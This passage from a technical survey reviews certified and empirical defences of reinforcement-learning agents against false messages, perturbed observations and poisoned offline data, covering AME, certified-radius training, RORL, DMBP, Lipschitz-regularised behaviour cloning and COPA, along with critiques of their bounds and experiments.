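counting only subsets of size k. The agent can check this at every step by counting votes, without knowing which messages are false. For continuous actions, more than half of all subsets must be honest. With nine messages and C = 2, this holds for k = 2 (21 of 36) but not for k = 3 (35 of 84). With k = 1, it holds whenever the honest messages are in the majority.

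For discrete actions, the guarantee covers the whole run. If the vote condition holds at every step, each action is one the agent might have taken on some honest subset. The return under attack is then at least the worst return the agent could get without an attack by acting on one honest subset at each step. This bound may be very low, because the subset at every step could be the least helpful one.

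For continuous actions, the chosen value lies between two values that honest subsets suggest. In Sun and colleagues' driving example, if honest messages suggest 40 and 50 mph, 45 is also safe. But when steering around an obstacle, a value between two safe ones can be unsafe. Suppose 10 honest pairs suggest full left, 11 suggest full right, and the attacker makes the other 15 suggest straight ahead. The median is straight ahead, which satisfies the theorem but hits the obstacle.

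The main tests used nine agents collecting food and ten distributors managing stock, with k = 2 and an attacker who misled one chosen agent. With one or two false messages, AME's reward stayed close to its reward without an attack. With three, where the theory no longer applies, AME still did better than ordinary training and training against a learned attacker. Under strong attacks, agents trained in those two ways sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

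AME also beat them in the food task when it acted on one random pair of messages without a vote, even though two false messages contaminate 13 of the 28 pairs. Part of its robustness therefore comes from relying on fewer messages. AME's certificate assumes that the agent's own sensors are accurate, so it does not cover perturbed observations.

### Training a team on the certified radius

A short literature search found no method from 2025 or 2026 that trains a team on propagated bounds. The closest is *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026), which trains on the certified radius from smoothing. Its four agents share one policy and must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid, where each sees only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it. Training combines attacked observations, the SA penalty and a small term that rewards a larger certified radius.

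| Training | Success without attack | Worst success over 21 attack settings | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Attacked observations and SA penalty | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| The same, then further training with the radius term | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |

The radius term came with 50,000 more training steps, a higher share of attacked observations and a stronger incentive to explore. Since the radius hardly changed, these other changes may explain the gain. The paper does not include a comparison run with the extra training alone.

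The 2.5% figure is also puzzling. Ahmed attributes it to a single gradient step with a budget of 0.20, yet the ordinary team succeeded 72.5% of the time under the worst of five ten-step PGD attacks at that budget. A longer search of the same box should reduce success at least as much, so the PGD attack was probably weak. Under PGD, the full method's advantage at this budget was only 10 points.

The certificate applies to a smoothed version of the policy, which succeeds only about 65% of the time without an attack. Ahmed therefore uses the policy without smoothing, so has no certificate. The smoothed version's certified radius of 0.141 is also small, since changing all 75 input values by 0.20 gives a perturbation of length 1.73.

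Training on interval bounds tightens them, as it did for RADIAL-DQN on Atari, although Ahmed rejected them as too loose for a network of this kind.

### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded runs, such as logs of human drivers, without letting it act during training. This is useful where trial and error would be dangerous. The main difficulty is that Q-values for situations missing from the data are guesses. An agent that acts during training can try an overrated action and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't.

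Perturbed observations make this worse. A false reading may be absent from the data, so the network's output for it is also a guess. The agent cannot collect experience under attack either. If the recorded drivers always braked early, the data do not show what to do when a false reading has already brought the car too close to the wall.

The SA penalties and interval bounds need only the network and recorded states, so they can be used offline. Certifying a single action also requires no new runs in the environment. ATLA does require new runs to train its adversary, and certifying returns by policy smoothing takes thousands of them.

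*RORL* (2022) smooths the policy and the Q-values around recorded states. Smoothing alone could give an unrecorded state the high value of its recorded neighbour, so RORL lowers the values of perturbed states. It bases the reduction on disagreement among several Q-networks, which indicates that the dataset contains little information about a state. For example, if the networks give braking an average value of 10 but disagree by 3, the agent might use 7. The paper reports considerable robustness in tests against several kinds of attack, but does not certify it. The search for harmful perturbations also slows training.

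DMBP (2024), a diffusion-based predictor, leaves the policy as it is and cleans each observation before the policy acts on it. It trains on unperturbed recordings. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), it withstood random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack in tests. The same paper notes that DMBP relies on knowing the true initial state, and that someone has to set the number of cleaning steps by hand for each size and type of noise. A defender would not know the size or type of an attack in advance. DMBP's robustness has also only been measured, not proved, and it did not stop the SHIFT attack of Sun and colleagues.

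The literature search found no 2025 or 2026 method that trains an offline agent on propagated bounds either. The closest work, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, imitates recorded expert actions and ignores rewards. Its training penalises the product of the layers' norms when it exceeds a chosen limit. Each table cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest of the average returns under random noise and two trained attacks.

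| Task (budget) | Ordinary imitation | With the Lipschitz limit | With Shen and colleagues' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.03) | 3,340 / 889 | 3,330 / 1,094 | 3,182 / 873 |
| Walker2d (0.03) | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,370 / 2,268 | 4,418 / 1,379 |
| Humanoid (0.03) | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,313 / 3,548 | 5,449 / 2,430 |
| CartPole (0.10) | 483 / 186 | 473 / 207 | 440 / 177 |

The limit raised the return under attack on every task and barely changed the clean return. The experiments were not fully offline, though, because the program selected each policy by its score in the simulator.

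The paper's bound on the loss of return is as loose as the earlier return bounds. For the CartPole policy, with a network constant of 10, a budget of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 20,000, although the discounted return cannot exceed 100.

### Poisoned recordings

Offline learning is also vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the recordings before training. *COPA* (2022) claims the first framework for certifying offline policies against this threat. The framework combines the decisions of several policies and certifies that an action stays the same and that the total reward stays above a lower bound.

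The usual method is to split the recordings into separate parts and train one policy on each. Suppose 50 policies vote, 40 for braking and 10 for driving on. One poisoned recording affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Fourteen poisoned recordings could reduce the vote to 26 against 24, and the car would still brake. COPA has three ways of combining decisions, each with its own certificate.

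Such a vote does not protect against perturbed observations, because all 50 policies read the same false sensor value and may all change their votes at once. Likewise, a certificate against perturbed observations does not cover poisoned data.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses differential privacy instead of separate parts. Training includes enough randomness that changing a few recordings can only slightly change the probability of getting any particular kind of policy. The method trains several policies this way, averages their scores for each action, and computes how far r poisoned recordings could move these averages. The chosen action is certified against r poisoned recordings if its lowest possible average is above every other action's highest.
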